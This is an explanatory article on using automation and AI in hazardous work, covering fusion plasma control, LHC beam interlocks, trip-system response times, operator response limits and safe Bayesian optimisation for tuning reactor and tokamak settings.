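# AI that acts faster than people in hazardous work: settings, speed and safety

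## What fast automation of hazardous work means

Fast automation of hazardous work means giving a machine control over a dangerous process because the process changes faster than a person can react, or because it has more adjustable values than a person can tune well. Some of these machines use artificial intelligence (AI), but many only follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. Nuclear fusion research, for example, involves a task that no person could do by hand.

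A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into charged particles. Tall plasmas hold their heat better than round ones, but they are vertically unstable, so a plasma that sits slightly too high or too low keeps moving in the same direction. The displacement grows as z(t) = z₀e^(γt), where z₀ is the starting displacement and γ is the growth rate. A simulation in *Praxist* (2026), modelled on the MAST-U tokamak in Britain, gives growth rates of 417 to 470 per second, within the range measured on the real machine. At that rate the displacement doubles about every 1.5 milliseconds. A plasma 1 millimetre off centre would be 5 centimetres off centre about 9 milliseconds later, while a person needs roughly 200 milliseconds to press a button after a light comes on.

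Losing the plasma this way ends the experiment and exposes the chamber wall to heat and electromagnetic forces (*On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate*, 2026). In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) counted 95 disruptions in 251 runs of a Chinese machine and attributed 77% of the disruptions to vertical displacement, though they note that this share depends on the experimental campaign. The damage is to equipment rather than people, as in much of the best evidence about very fast control.

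### The feedback loop

A feedback loop, which repeatedly measures a process and corrects it, keeps the plasma in place. On EXL-50U, instruments estimate the plasma's height, a computer compares it with the target and calculates a voltage, and a power supply applies that voltage to a coil whose magnetic field pushes the plasma back. Xing and colleagues ran this cycle every 0.1 milliseconds in their simulations. The speed of the response also depends on how quickly measurements arrive. The simulations included a measurement delay of 1 millisecond, so the controller always worked from a height ten cycles old.

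The machine's routine controller contains no AI. It uses a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) formula, a standard tool of control engineering:

u = K_p e + K_i ∫e dt + K_d de/dt

Here u is the voltage and e is the gap between the target height and the measured one. The three K values determine how strongly the controller responds to the present gap, the gap accumulated over time and the gap's rate of change. Each K is a setting, a value that governs how a process runs. Speeds, temperatures, doses, delays and thresholds can also be settings. People choose the K values beforehand, with time to think, and the formula then runs thousands of times a second without human involvement.

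A control loop corrects only what it measures. According to *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate*, a plasma can stay exactly at its target height while the growth rate of its vertical instability climbs to a dangerous level, because the changes that raise the growth rate do not show up in the plasma's position.

### Trips, safe states and fixed interlocks

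Hazardous plants therefore add a second kind of automation, called a trip, for when ordinary control fails. A trip automatically takes the process to a safe state when a measured quantity crosses a limit. In a safe state, people can leave the process alone without it causing harm.

Cutting the power is often enough to put a system in a safe state, but not always. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, points out that some processes need continued action to stay safe, such as emergency cooling or the injection of a chemical that slows the reaction. Similarly, a flying drone falls if it switches off its motors. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on drones for inspecting underground mines, in which the engineers chose to have a drone retrace its path and land if it lost its signal.

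The HSE distinguishes a trip from an interlock, which blocks a control action that might start a hazard. Accelerator engineers use "interlock" for both, and this broader sense is more useful for a comparison with AI. A fixed interlock is a rule that engineers set in advance to block or force a particular action under a particular condition, whereas an alarm only alerts someone.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 27-kilometre particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, relies on fixed interlocks. As Sakharov (2026) explains in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, magnets, power supplies, beam-loss monitors and other subsystems each supply a permit, a yes-or-no signal. The beam may circulate only while every required permit is present, and the loss of one sends the beam out of the ring. *Fast Failures in the LHC and the future High Luminosity LHC* (2020) gives the timing. Once a subsystem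 has confirmed a failure, the message takes up to 100 microseconds to reach the beam dumping system, which waits up to 89 microseconds for a gap in the beam and then takes another 89 to empty the ring. The total is at most 278 microseconds, or about three circuits of the beam.

Fixed interlocks suited hazards like this one long before anyone proposed AI for them, because the warning sign is a quantity crossing a limit and the correct response is always the same. The time available, from the start of a dangerous deviation until nobody can prevent the harm, also leaves little room for elaborate computation. Sakharov expresses this constraint as an inequality: supervisory software that takes longer than the time available cannot replace a hardware interlock. Some LHC failures happen too fast even for hardware interlocks, so a block of absorbing material already in the beam's path provides the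 protection.

### How a learned controller differs

A learned controller is a control program trained on data or simulation rather than built from rules that engineers wrote. Xing and colleagues trained one for EXL-50U by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical reward. At each step, the reward was how much closer the plasma had moved to its target. Training for 100,000 simulated steps produced a neural network, with four layers of 256 units, that converts a measured height into a voltage. They later used it to control the real plasma during fixed windows of a run.

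That network learned the rule that connects height to voltage, and nobody can simply read the rule from the network's numbers. An engineer can list the conditions under which an interlock should act and test them, but confidence in a learned controller has to come largely from the cases people have tried. Farrell and colleagues treat the choice as a compromise, since rule-based systems are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones typically scale better.

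Learned systems can also get worse without anyone touching them. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies at home and abroad, lists model drift among the risks: accuracy falls when a plant's data move away from the data used in training, for instance after a change to the production process. (The same guidance counts the simple programmed logic of industrial controllers as a form of AI, so the label alone does not show whether a system learns.)

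Interlocks can still fail. The HSE observes that actuators, the valves and switches that carry out a trip, are frequently the least reliable part of the trip system, and better decision-making does not keep a valve from sticking.

The case for learning is stronger where no single limit captures the problem. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (Wai, Boyer and colleagues, 2026) explains that shaping a tokamak plasma typically takes 10 to 20 coils, each of which strongly affects several features of the shape. Even here there is a conventional alternative to learning, which inverts a model of the coils' effects. The tutorial uses it partly because operators can interpret and tune it easily.

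### False trips and missed hazards

A protective system, whether fixed or learned, can make two kinds of error. A false trip is a protective action taken when there is no hazard. A missed hazard is one that the system responds to too late or not at all.

Sakharov gives priority to preventing missed hazards because at the LHC they can wreck equipment, whereas a false trip loses research time, but adds that frequent false trips can make real faults hard to pick out among unnecessary interventions. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. LHC subsystems wait, sometimes for a few circuits of the beam, before confirming an abnormal reading, so that a momentary spike does not trigger a beam dump. That wait uses up time that may be needed to extract the beam. According to *Fast Failures in the LHC and the future High Luminosity LHC*, the designers require that no fast failure cause critical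 beam losses in fewer than ten circuits.

When a hazard is rare, most trips can be false even if the monitor's error rate is low, so CISA advises operators to compare false positives with how often real events occur. Suppose a monitor checks a process every second and trips wrongly once in a million checks. It will produce about 32 false trips a year. If the real hazard occurs once a year, about 97% of trips will be false.

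### From milliseconds to hours

Most hazardous work involves processes that change more slowly than a plasma. The first two rows below use published figures. The other four are invented examples with the arithmetic shown, and figures for real installations vary widely around them.

| Task | Pace of the danger | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Particle beam protection | No critical losses allowed within about 0.9 milliseconds | Ten circuits of the LHC, the design requirement in *Fast Failures in the LHC and the future High Luminosity LHC* |
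| Plasma position control | Displacement doubles in about 1.5 milliseconds | Simulation in *Praxist* |
| Robot cell | About 0.6 seconds to contact | Illustrative: a person walks the last metre at 1.6 metres per second |
| Emergency braking | About 1.4 seconds to impact | Illustrative: a car at 50 km/h, an obstacle 20 metres ahead |
| Chemical reactor | About 20 minutes to the limit | Illustrative: a margin of 40°C, a rise of 2°C per minute |
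| Water treatment | About 4 hours to the outlet | Illustrative: wrongly dosed water passes through a tank holding four hours' flow |

Where equipment is slow to respond, the time left to act is shorter than these figures. A car needs distance to stop, so its brakes must come on well before the 1.4 seconds are up.

In the last two rows, an operator has time to look at a screen, doubt it and phone a colleague, so the argument for AI there depends more on the number of settings than on reaction speed. But slow processes can turn fast. The HSE warns that exothermic reactions, which give off heat, are unstable and especially hard to control. If a reactor's stirrer loses its blades, cooling gets worse and the reaction can run away, as heat speeds it up and it produces more heat. A rotation sensor on the stirrer's shaft wouldn't detect the fault, because the shaft still turns without blades, so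 the regulator recommends measuring torque instead.

### Three jobs for AI

In its least intrusive role, the AI recommends settings for a person to approve. An engineer reads the proposal and puts it through the plant's usual procedure for changes. A bad recommendation does harm only if somebody accepts it, although people under pressure do accept bad advice.

An AI system may adjust settings continuously, changing a target temperature or flow rate while conventional controllers carry out the change. *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI* gives a hypothetical example from an oil refinery. An optimiser instructed to maximise output without exceeding the equipment's limits runs a unit very close to those limits, because doing so yields 1 or 2% more. This follows its instructions, but a sticking valve or drifting instrument that the unit could previously have tolerated can now push it out of control.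 No single adjustment looks like an error, so an operator watching for errors would probably not notice a problem.

The third job is to act directly on the equipment, as the EXL-50U network does when it sets the coil voltage. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, argues that risk depends more on what a system may change (its authority) than on its capability. The closer a system comes to direct control, the shorter the path from a digital decision to a physical consequence. He would let AI optimise a process but keep the final protection where the AI cannot change it.

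Official guidance is cautious about this third job. The HSE calls the use of learning systems for direct process control novel, in an old document that describes parts of IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard, as drafts. CISA's 2025 guidance still recommends limiting AI's active control of industrial equipment without a human in the loop. It also advises that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. The first recommendation is reasonable for a waterworks, but taken literally it would rule out the plasma controller, because a person can't intervene within a cycle of 0.1 milliseconds.

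### What speed gains and what it costs

Earlier action is the benefit hardest to dispute, because people cannot control a plasma or a particle beam manually. Fixed automated systems already provide this benefit, however, so it is not specific to AI. A claim more specific to AI is that it allows finer adjustment. Xing and colleagues report that on EXL-50U the learned controller was about as accurate as the PID formula and used less coil effort. That result shows greater efficiency, but not yet greater safety. Automation may also keep people away from danger. Farrell and colleagues cite the nuclear sector, where autonomous systems can reduce the need to send workers into unsafe areas. Remote control can do much of this too, so autonomy adds most where the link to the operator may fail, as in a mine.

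The risk comes from the speed itself, because a machine that acts before a person could intervene also acts before a person could notice that it is wrong. CISA says that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

How much this matters depends on how good a check the person was. The HSE assumes that an operator who must respond to a hazard in a well-designed system will fail one time in ten, or one time in a hundred at best. So a person with enough time is a modest safeguard, and a faster machine may well prevent more harm on average. But people and machines tend to fail on different occasions. An operator may distrust a reading that a controller would act on, and in a slow process the operator can stop the mistaken action. In a fast process, people have to anticipate such mistakes when they choose the settings and limits and test the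 system, or build a separate device that can override the controller in time.

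## Working out how much time there is to act

A protective system has to be faster than the hazard, so its designer starts by comparing the time available with the system's response time. The response time covers sensing the deviation, deciding what to do, sending the command and waiting for the equipment to take effect. If it is longer than the time available, a better decision won't help. Both times are hard to determine, and engineers disagree even about when to start measuring.

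### When the clock starts

Engineers in the process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining, call the time available the process safety time. IEC 61511, the standard for trip systems in those industries, defines it as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that would follow if no trip acted. Ed Marszal, a member of the standard's committee, argued in a January 2025 podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis, that this definition misleads designers. His example is a reactor that loses its cooling pump. The coolant keeps moving for a while, then heat builds up, and the temperature leaves its normal range and eventually reaches the trip point. The thermometer registers this late because the metal pocket around it has to warm up first. All of these delays count towards the process safety time, but they pass before the trip can act.

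Suppose the vessel would burst 20 minutes after the pump fails, and the thermometer reading reaches the trip point after 14. The process safety time is 20 minutes, but the trip has only 6 minutes to work. If an engineer allowed 10 minutes for the response, as half of 20, the trip would finish 24 minutes after the pump failed, which is 4 minutes after the vessel burst.

The committee's solution is a second term, maximum equipment response time, which is measured from when the instrument reaches the trip point. Marszal said in the podcast episode that "process safety time" will stay because so many people use it, but that the new term will replace it in the clause on how quickly a trip must respond. The podcast's published summary goes further and describes the committee as retiring the old term altogether. Marszal expected the revised standard in 2026.

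Other engineers had already moved the start of the clock. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, measures process safety time from the trip point, on the grounds that nobody may know when the original failure happened. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, quote the official definition and then measure from the alarm point:

time = (value at which the hazard occurs − value at the alarm) / rate of change

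One of Akintoye and Harrow's cases is a compressor in a plant that makes para-xylene, with an alarm at 80°C and a design limit of 120°C. If the temperature rose by 4°C per minute (an invented rate), it would take 10 minutes to go from the alarm to the limit. Real rates change as a fault develops, so they check each estimate against a dynamic simulation of the plant.

Two competent people can give different process safety times for the same reactor if they choose different start or end points. A design file therefore needs to record both. The end point matters because a hazard can become unpreventable before it happens. For example, a vessel may keep heating for some time after the coolant returns.

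### How long a machine takes

Marszal's usual specification allows 10 seconds for a trip, with one second for the sensor, one for the computer that decides, and eight for the valve. The sensor and computer normally need only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds each. A valve closes at roughly one inch per second, so a 6-inch valve takes about 6 seconds and a 30-inch valve about 30. With a 6-inch valve and 0.3 seconds each for the sensor and computer, the whole response takes 6.6 seconds. Computing accounts for less than 5% of that, so a faster algorithm would save almost no time. An overspeeding compressor has to be tripped within a second or two, so the designer has to look for faster equipment before faster software.

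Communication takes a small part of the total time in a single plant, but its share is larger when the other steps are fast. In the LHC's beam protection, sending the message to the dumping system can take more than a third of the time between a confirmed failure and the ring being clear of beam.

Equipment also slows with age, as valves stick and deposits build up on sensors. A common rule of thumb requires the response time to be less than half the time available. Dearden calls this rule somewhat arbitrary. He calculated that a trip using half the available time when new would use all of it after ten years if its response time grew by about 7% a year, a rate he considers disconcertingly high for a well-designed system. For valves and sensors on clean duty he suggests 2%, which multiplies the response time by 1.22 over ten years, so a new trip could use up to 82% of the available time. He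 offers these percentages for lack of better figures and asks users to replace them with their own measurements.

Marszal rejects the half-time rule for trips and requires only that the trip's total time be shorter than the time the equipment has. That condition is correct, but a trip that barely meets it when new may fail it a few years later. Dearden's version is more useful in practice because the maintenance team times the trip at every test and acts if it is slowing faster than the design allowed.

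A learned controller needs the same calculation, but its computing time can vary from one decision to the next, so in hazardous work the time available should be compared with its slowest decision. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Praxist plasma simulation, also describes a harmless example from factory scheduling. A neural network and a search program had two seconds to produce a new plan after each disruption, and a separate watchdog used a simple fixed rule if they missed the deadline. One version produced better schedules on average but ran past two seconds on six decisions. Its successor searched for less time, and its slowest decision took 1.75 seconds.

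### How long a person takes

A person's response also has parts: noticing the problem, diagnosing it and acting. A driver taking over from an automated car goes through the same stages in seconds. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives the process industry's tests for relying on an operator. An IPL, or independent protection layer, is a safeguard that works even if the others fail.

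The first test compares the allowed response time, within which the operator must finish responding, with the process safety time. Bridges and colleagues usually want the allowed response time to be at most half the process safety time. It should also be more than 10 minutes if the operator has to do anything out in the plant, or more than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room. The cases below are illustrative.

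| Time available | Allowed response time | From the control room | Out in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | Passes | Passes |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | Passes | Fails |
| 8 minutes | 4 minutes | Fails | Fails |

An operator must have more than 10 minutes to respond from the control room and more than 20 to respond in the plant. The paper uses "allowed response time" inconsistently, because elsewhere the term means the whole interval from the alarm point to the point of no return. It is safer to read the paper as halving that interval.

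A case that passes this test can still fail the next one, in which the plant adds up the time needed to notice the fault, diagnose it and act. An operator notices within moments if an alarm sounds, but may take four hours if the fault would be found only on a four-hourly round. For diagnosis, Bridges and colleagues set 5 minutes for a simple unit and 10 for a complex one, assuming a clear alarm and a written guide. A plant cannot count on a person to diagnose a fault nobody has seen before. At least two senior operators and an engineer then estimate how long the action takes. Suppose the 30-minute case involves a complex unit, with 1 minute to notice, 10 to diagnose and 6 to act. The total is 17 minutes, which is over the 15 allowed.

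The 10-minute figure for diagnosis comes from nuclear power. Swain estimated in 1983, as cited by Bridges and colleagues, that control-room staff have a 90% chance of making the right diagnosis if they have at least 10 minutes, and a 99% chance if they have 40. These times cover only diagnosis, so the operator needs more time to act. US rules require nuclear operators to take a yearly test on abnormal procedures, which is uncommon in the chemical industry.

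Akintoye and Harrow cite stricter guidance from EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, which recommends a minimum of about 20 to 30 minutes for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. By that standard, the 15 minutes in the first row of the table would not be enough. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults on the para-xylene plant: an overheating compressor, a column with a blocked outlet and a draining column sump. All three left far less time than the recommended minimum, and the pair concluded that the alarms could not count as effective safety layers.

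The half-time rule is better justified for people than for valves because people, unlike a sticking valve, can use spare time to catch their own mistakes. Bridges and colleagues use a table of error multipliers based partly on a method from the US nuclear regulator. In their table, an operator with about two-thirds of the normal time for a task is ten times as likely to fail. One with more than twice the normal time, and more than 20 minutes, is between half and one-tenth as likely to fail.

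Drills offer more direct evidence. At sites in Malaysia, Canada and the United States, staff handed randomly chosen operators a card describing an alarm and timed their responses. All 98 responses were correct and within the time limit. Average times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes depending on the alarm, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. If real emergencies were like the drills, 98 successes would make a failure rate above about 3% unlikely, well under the one in ten that plants normally assume. But the drills didn't test whether operators would notice an alarm, and nobody was in danger. Some alarms also had only five drills each, and five successes are compatible with a failure rate of over 40%. The 3% figure holds only if operators respond to different alarms in much the same way, as the three companies believe.

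### When the danger accelerates

Dividing the margin by the rate of change works when a quantity drifts steadily. In an unstable process the rate itself keeps rising, and the calculation needs a logarithm:

t = (1/g) ln(x_max/x₀)

Here x₀ is the starting displacement, x_max is the largest displacement the equipment can still reverse, and g is the growth rate (γ in the earlier plasma formula). With g = 450 per second, a plasma that starts 1 millimetre off centre reaches an illustrative limit of 100 millimetres in (1/450) × ln 100, or about 10 milliseconds. Li and colleagues cite growth rates of 380 to 500 per second from measurements on MAST-U, and across that range the time varies between about 9 and 12 milliseconds.

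Wai and colleagues give sample growth rates for four other tokamaks. The last column applies the same calculation to each.

| Tokamak | Growth rate, per second | From 1 mm to 100 mm |
|---|---|---|
| MAST-U, Britain | 380–500 | 9–12 milliseconds |
| DIII-D, United States | 100–400 | 12–46 milliseconds |
| NSTX-U, United States | 30–120 | 38–150 milliseconds |
| KSTAR, South Korea | 20 | 230 milliseconds |
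| ITER, under construction in France | 5–20 | 230–920 milliseconds |

A person who needs 200 milliseconds to press a button might just manage one correction on ITER, but the plasma needs corrections continuously.

A delay of length d multiplies the displacement by e^(gd) before any correction begins. At a growth rate g of 450 per second, that factor is about 1.6 for a delay of 1 millisecond and 9.5 for 5 milliseconds. With the longer delay, the controller has to start responding before the plasma is about 10.5 millimetres off centre, or the plasma will pass 100 millimetres before the coil acts. Uncertainty in the growth rate matters more here than in the previous calculation. Over the range of growth rates measured on MAST-U, the factor for 5 milliseconds runs from 6.7 to 12.

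The growth factor understates the effect of delay. Wai and colleagues report that a delay of 0.1 milliseconds perceptibly affects vertical control on NSTX-U, although the displacement there grows by only about 1% in that time. A feedback loop that works from old measurements also tends to push too hard or too late, which the growth factor does not include.

The formula applies only to small displacements. *Non-linear instability at large vertical displacements in the MAST Tokamak* reports experiments on MAST, the predecessor of MAST-U, indicating that the plasma becomes much more unstable beyond 0.4 metres. An estimate that assumed a constant growth rate out to that distance would overestimate the time available to act.

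### Closing a gap

When the response time is too long, a designer can slow the process, detect the deviation earlier, fit a fixed interlock or use a faster, more capable controller, possibly a learned one. For an unstable process, slowing it tends to help more than earlier detection, because the time available grows only with the logarithm of the sensor's sensitivity. In the MAST-U example, detecting a displacement of 0.1 millimetres instead of 1 extends the time from about 10 milliseconds to 15. Halving the growth rate extends it to 20 and also cuts the growth during a 5-millisecond delay from a factor of 9.5 to about 3.

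Metal near a plasma slows its movement, because that movement induces currents in the metal whose magnetic field opposes it. The simulations in *Compact Experimental Negative TriAngUlarity Reactor (CENTAUR)* (2026), a design study for a new tokamak, include tungsten plates for this purpose. The estimated growth rate is about 12 per second, so the plasma's displacement would take nearly 0.4 seconds to grow from 1 to 100 millimetres. Metal plates need no software or power supply, but designers have to include them early and are always tempted to use the extra stability for something else. The CENTAUR study suggests that the plasma could be made taller for better performance, which would tend to make it less stable again.

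Earlier detection is often the cheapest improvement where a quantity drifts steadily. On Akintoye and Harrow's compressor, lowering the alarm from 80°C to 70°C would give 25% more time at a constant rate of heating. But the compressor normally runs at 62°C, so false alarms would become more likely. Measuring something closer to the cause can give an earlier warning without adding false alarms. In Marszal's reactor, a flow meter on the coolant line could reveal the pump failure minutes before the thermometer did. A learned monitor might also help by recognising a pattern across many instruments before any one reaches its limit. If the monitor only adds an earlier warning and the existing trip stays in place, the plant is no worse protected than before when the monitor misses a hazard, provided people don't come to rely on it.

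A fixed interlock is usually the right choice where one limit and one response cover the hazard. In the 8-minute case, the time is too short for an operator by either test but ample for a trip that takes 10 seconds. Bridges and colleagues value operators partly because they can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown, and a fixed interlock loses that advantage. Careful placement of the trip point can recover some of it.

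The case for a learned controller is strongest when many quantities interact, the process needs constant correction, and it has no safe state that it can reach quickly. Speed alone does not justify one. MAST-U's control system runs every 0.1 milliseconds, and *The FreeGSNKE Pulse Design Tool (FPDT)* (2026) reproduces its vertical control in simulation with an ordinary PID formula. AI can also help design a controller without controlling the process itself. Li and colleagues gave a team of AI agents hours to write and test control code for a simulated MAST-U, and the agents produced a conventional controller with no neural network. It kept the plasma under control for 1,264 of 1,500 time steps, against 1,222 for a controller modelled on the machine's own design, although it completed one fewer run.

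Learned controllers have yet to be proven on some of the factors in the time calculation. Xing and colleagues found that their network for EXL-50U performed better with a conventional integral term added to correct for differences between the simulation and the machine. They say that delay, limits on coil voltage and changes in growth rate, among other things, need careful treatment as testing on the machine expands.

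No controller can make up for equipment that is too weak. *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* simulated a plasma with a growth rate of only 11.2 per second, about 40 times slower than on MAST-U. The plasma still escaped control within 0.8 seconds because the coils were limited to 500 volts, which was too little to counteract the instability. A stronger power supply or a less demanding plasma shape would have helped, but a better algorithm would still have needed more voltage than the coils could receive.

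AI is just as likely to be the wrong choice when there is plenty of time to act. In one hazard review that Bridges and colleagues reproduce, operators have more than 60 minutes to switch storage tanks after a low-level alarm. The review team recommended writing the response into a troubleshooting guide and having every operator practise it once a year.

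## Using AI to choose the settings of a dangerous process

Engineers usually have time to choose settings carefully, but they can rarely calculate the best values in advance. Someone has to test some values, and on hazardous equipment a bad trial can itself cause damage.

In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) of the South Korean robot maker Neuromeka describe training a robot to solder cables onto electric motors. When they used reinforcement learning on the real workstation, the robot's exploratory movements repeatedly damaged the soldering iron's tip and the cables, so they trained it on human demonstrations instead. A soldering tip is cheap to replace, but exploring in the same way with the feed rate of an exothermic reaction could destroy the reactor. Trials in a simulator harm nobody, but a simulator is likely to be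 least accurate in dangerous conditions, because the plant has the least data about them.

### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next trial

Bayesian optimisation is a search method for problems where each trial is expensive and there can only be a few. It runs in a cycle:

1. Engineers choose which settings to vary and which result to improve, and enter the results of any past trials.
2. A statistical model estimates the result for every untried setting and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate.
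3. A scoring rule combines the estimate with the uncertainty, and the program proposes the setting with the highest score.
4. Engineers run the trial and enter the result, which updates the model for the next round.

The model is usually a Gaussian process, which treats the results at neighbouring settings as correlated. Suppose it predicts a result μ(x) with standard deviation σ(x) at setting x, and a trial at another setting, x₁, gives the result y₁. If measurement noise is negligible, the new prediction and uncertainty at x are:

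μ′(x) = μ(x) + ρ × [σ(x)/σ(x₁)] × [y₁ − μ(x₁)]

σ′(x) = σ(x) × √(1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the assumed correlation in the model between results at the two settings. When ρ is close to 1, a trial at x₁ removes most of the uncertainty at x, and any difference between the trial's result and its predicted value shifts the prediction at x by almost as much. When ρ is close to 0, the trial gives almost no information about x. Engineers choose a function, called the kernel, that sets how quickly ρ falls as settings move apart.

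A common scoring rule is the upper confidence bound, μ(x) + ασ(x), where μ(x) is the predicted result of setting x and σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction. A setting can score well on either term, and a larger α makes the search favor settings with more uncertain results.

The invented figures below are for a chemical reactor. The temperature margin is how far the hottest point in the reactor is below its temperature limit, and the plant requires at least 5°C. The optimistic and pessimistic figures are two standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

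| Feed rate (litres per minute) | Output (kg per hour) | Optimistic output | Temperature margin (°C) | Pessimistic margin (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 ± 1 | 102 | 20 ± 1 | 18 |
| 12 | 108 ± 3 | 114 | 15 ± 2 | 11 |
| 14 | 112 ± 6 | 124 | 10 ± 4 | 2 |

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation that maximises output would try 14 litres per minute next, because that setting has the highest optimistic output, 124. By the model's estimates, that trial has about a one in ten chance of breaking the 5°C requirement.

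### Restricting the search to safe settings

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, addressed this problem with an algorithm called SafeOpt. It may try a setting only if the pessimistic estimate clears the safety limit:

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h

Here h is the limit and β sets the safety margin in standard deviations. Engineers have to supply at least one setting they already know to be safe, because the search needs a starting point.

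With β = 2 and h = 5°C, the program may try 10 or 12 litres per minute but not 14. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which used SafeOpt to tune a drone's controller, explains how the algorithm chooses among the permitted settings. SafeOpt looks at the settings that might beat the best result so far or enlarge the safe region, and tries the one with the most uncertain result, which in this example is 12 litres per minute.

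Suppose the trial at 12 gives a margin of 16°C, one degree better than predicted, and the model uses a correlation of 0.87 between the margins at 12 and 14. The update raises the estimated margin at 14 from 10°C to 11.7°C and halves its standard deviation to about 2°C. The pessimistic margin there rises from 2°C to 7.8°C, so the program may now try 14. The safe region grows outward in this way from the known starting point. However, the search cannot jump across a band of dangerous settings, even if a better, safe setting lies beyond it.

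The original SafeOpt applied its limit to the same quantity it was trying to improve. According to *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), later versions can handle several separate limits. A reactor needs one of these versions because its output and its temperature are separate quantities.

### How the guarantee breaks

SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the real process stays within the model's uncertainty bounds. The correlation of 0.87 in the reactor example was an assumption about how smoothly the temperature changes with the feed rate. If the reaction can suddenly speed up between 12 and 14 litres per minute, a correlation of 0.3 might be more accurate. The same trial result would then give a pessimistic margin of only 3°C at 14, and that setting should stay forbidden. Good results at 10 and 12 don't show which correlation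 is right.

In SafeOpt, this assumption is an upper bound on the RKHS norm, which measures how sharply a function can vary for a given kernel. *PACSBO* (2024) points out that a bound set too high makes the search overcautious, one set too low can lead to unsafe trials, and nobody has a clear way to find a tight bound for an unknown process.

The theory supplies a formula for β, but the bounds it gives are often too wide to be useful, so programmers tend to use a constant such as 2 instead. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that this removes the safety guarantee. In one of its experiments, 2,862 of 10,000 runs broke the safety limit. The paper therefore uses theoretically valid bounds in the working algorithm, but these still depend on knowing the RKHS norm. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody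 can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice while their safety depends on a bound on that norm.

*PACSBO* estimates the norm from the trial data, which is less arbitrary than guessing it. But all the trials come from the region that already looks safe, so they may miss a sharp change just outside it. The 2025 follow-up proposes a different algorithm, LosBO, to avoid relying on the norm.

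The original SafeOpt also assumed a limit on the slope, which is easier for an engineer to check against physics. If the reactor's margin can shrink by at most 3°C for each extra litre per minute, a measured margin of 16°C at 12 litres per minute means a margin of at least 10°C at 14, whatever the correlation. But if a reaction can run away, there may be no slope limit that anyone would approve.

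SafeOpt is still a sensible way to reduce the number of bad trials, and it is better than an unrestricted search or manual tuning by an impatient engineer. It does not replace a trip, so a plant that tunes its settings this way should keep its trips active throughout and prevent the program from changing their limits, as Koelemij recommends for AI in general.

### Tuning a fusion machine between shots

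The most informative trial on a large hazardous machine used Bayesian optimisation without a safety limit. In *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent tearing instabilities in the DIII-D tokamak. In these instabilities, the magnetic field forms "islands" that let energy escape, which can end in a disruption. Microwave sources called gyrotrons can suppress them by heating the plasma and driving current in the right place.

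Each run of the machine, called a shot, lasts a few seconds. The team chose the gyrotron angles before each shot and kept them fixed until it ended, so the program tuned the machine but did not control the plasma during the shot. Sonker and colleagues acknowledge that settings fixed in advance cannot respond to an unexpected change in the plasma. Learned controllers that act during a shot face much tighter time limits.

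The method combined predictions within each shot with corrections between shots. A neural network, trained on 15,000 one-step changes recorded at DIII-D between 2010 and 2019, simulated how the plasma would develop during a shot, and a second network predicted when a tearing instability would appear. These predictions were often wrong, partly because repairs and earlier experiments keep changing the machine, and there was too little new data to retrain the network in the few minutes between shots. So after each shot, the program fitted a Gaussian process, which needs far less data, to the prediction errors. It then chose the next heating pattern using the upper confidence bound, which favours a long predicted stable time and high uncertainty.

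The team had only two hours on the real machine, and the neural network's predictions gave the search a useful starting point. When the team replayed 281 past experiments, an ordinary Gaussian process without the network took more than 500 steps to settle on good choices.

Sonker and colleagues recreated an old shot that had developed a tearing instability, then ran eight shots with heating patterns chosen by the program. Four avoided the instability. People had chosen the heating by hand in 61 earlier experiments with very similar settings, and 47 of those developed it. The share that avoided the instability rose from 23% to 50%, which Sonker and colleagues describe as a 117% improvement.

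They also say that eight shots are too few for statistical significance. If the true success rate were still 23%, four or more successes in eight shots would happen about 9% of the time. The plasma stayed stable for an average of 3.3 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds in the earlier experiments. That gain came entirely from the successful shots, because the four failures became unstable after 2.3 seconds on average. Some successes and failures differed only slightly, with one success staying stable for 3.65 seconds and one failure for 3.51. The result is encouraging for eight attempts at a difficult problem, but it needs repeating.

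The team did not need a safety limit because failure was the normal outcome for this kind of plasma and had happened many times on DIII-D. A disruption could severely damage a larger machine such as ITER, so tuning by trial there would need a restriction like SafeOpt's. Sonker and colleagues also found that DIII-D did not deliver exactly the heating requested, because of faults, noise and changes in the number of available gyrotrons, so they gave the model the measured heating instead. This mismatch would be more serious in a safe search, because the search could choose a permitted setting and the equipment could apply a forbidden one.

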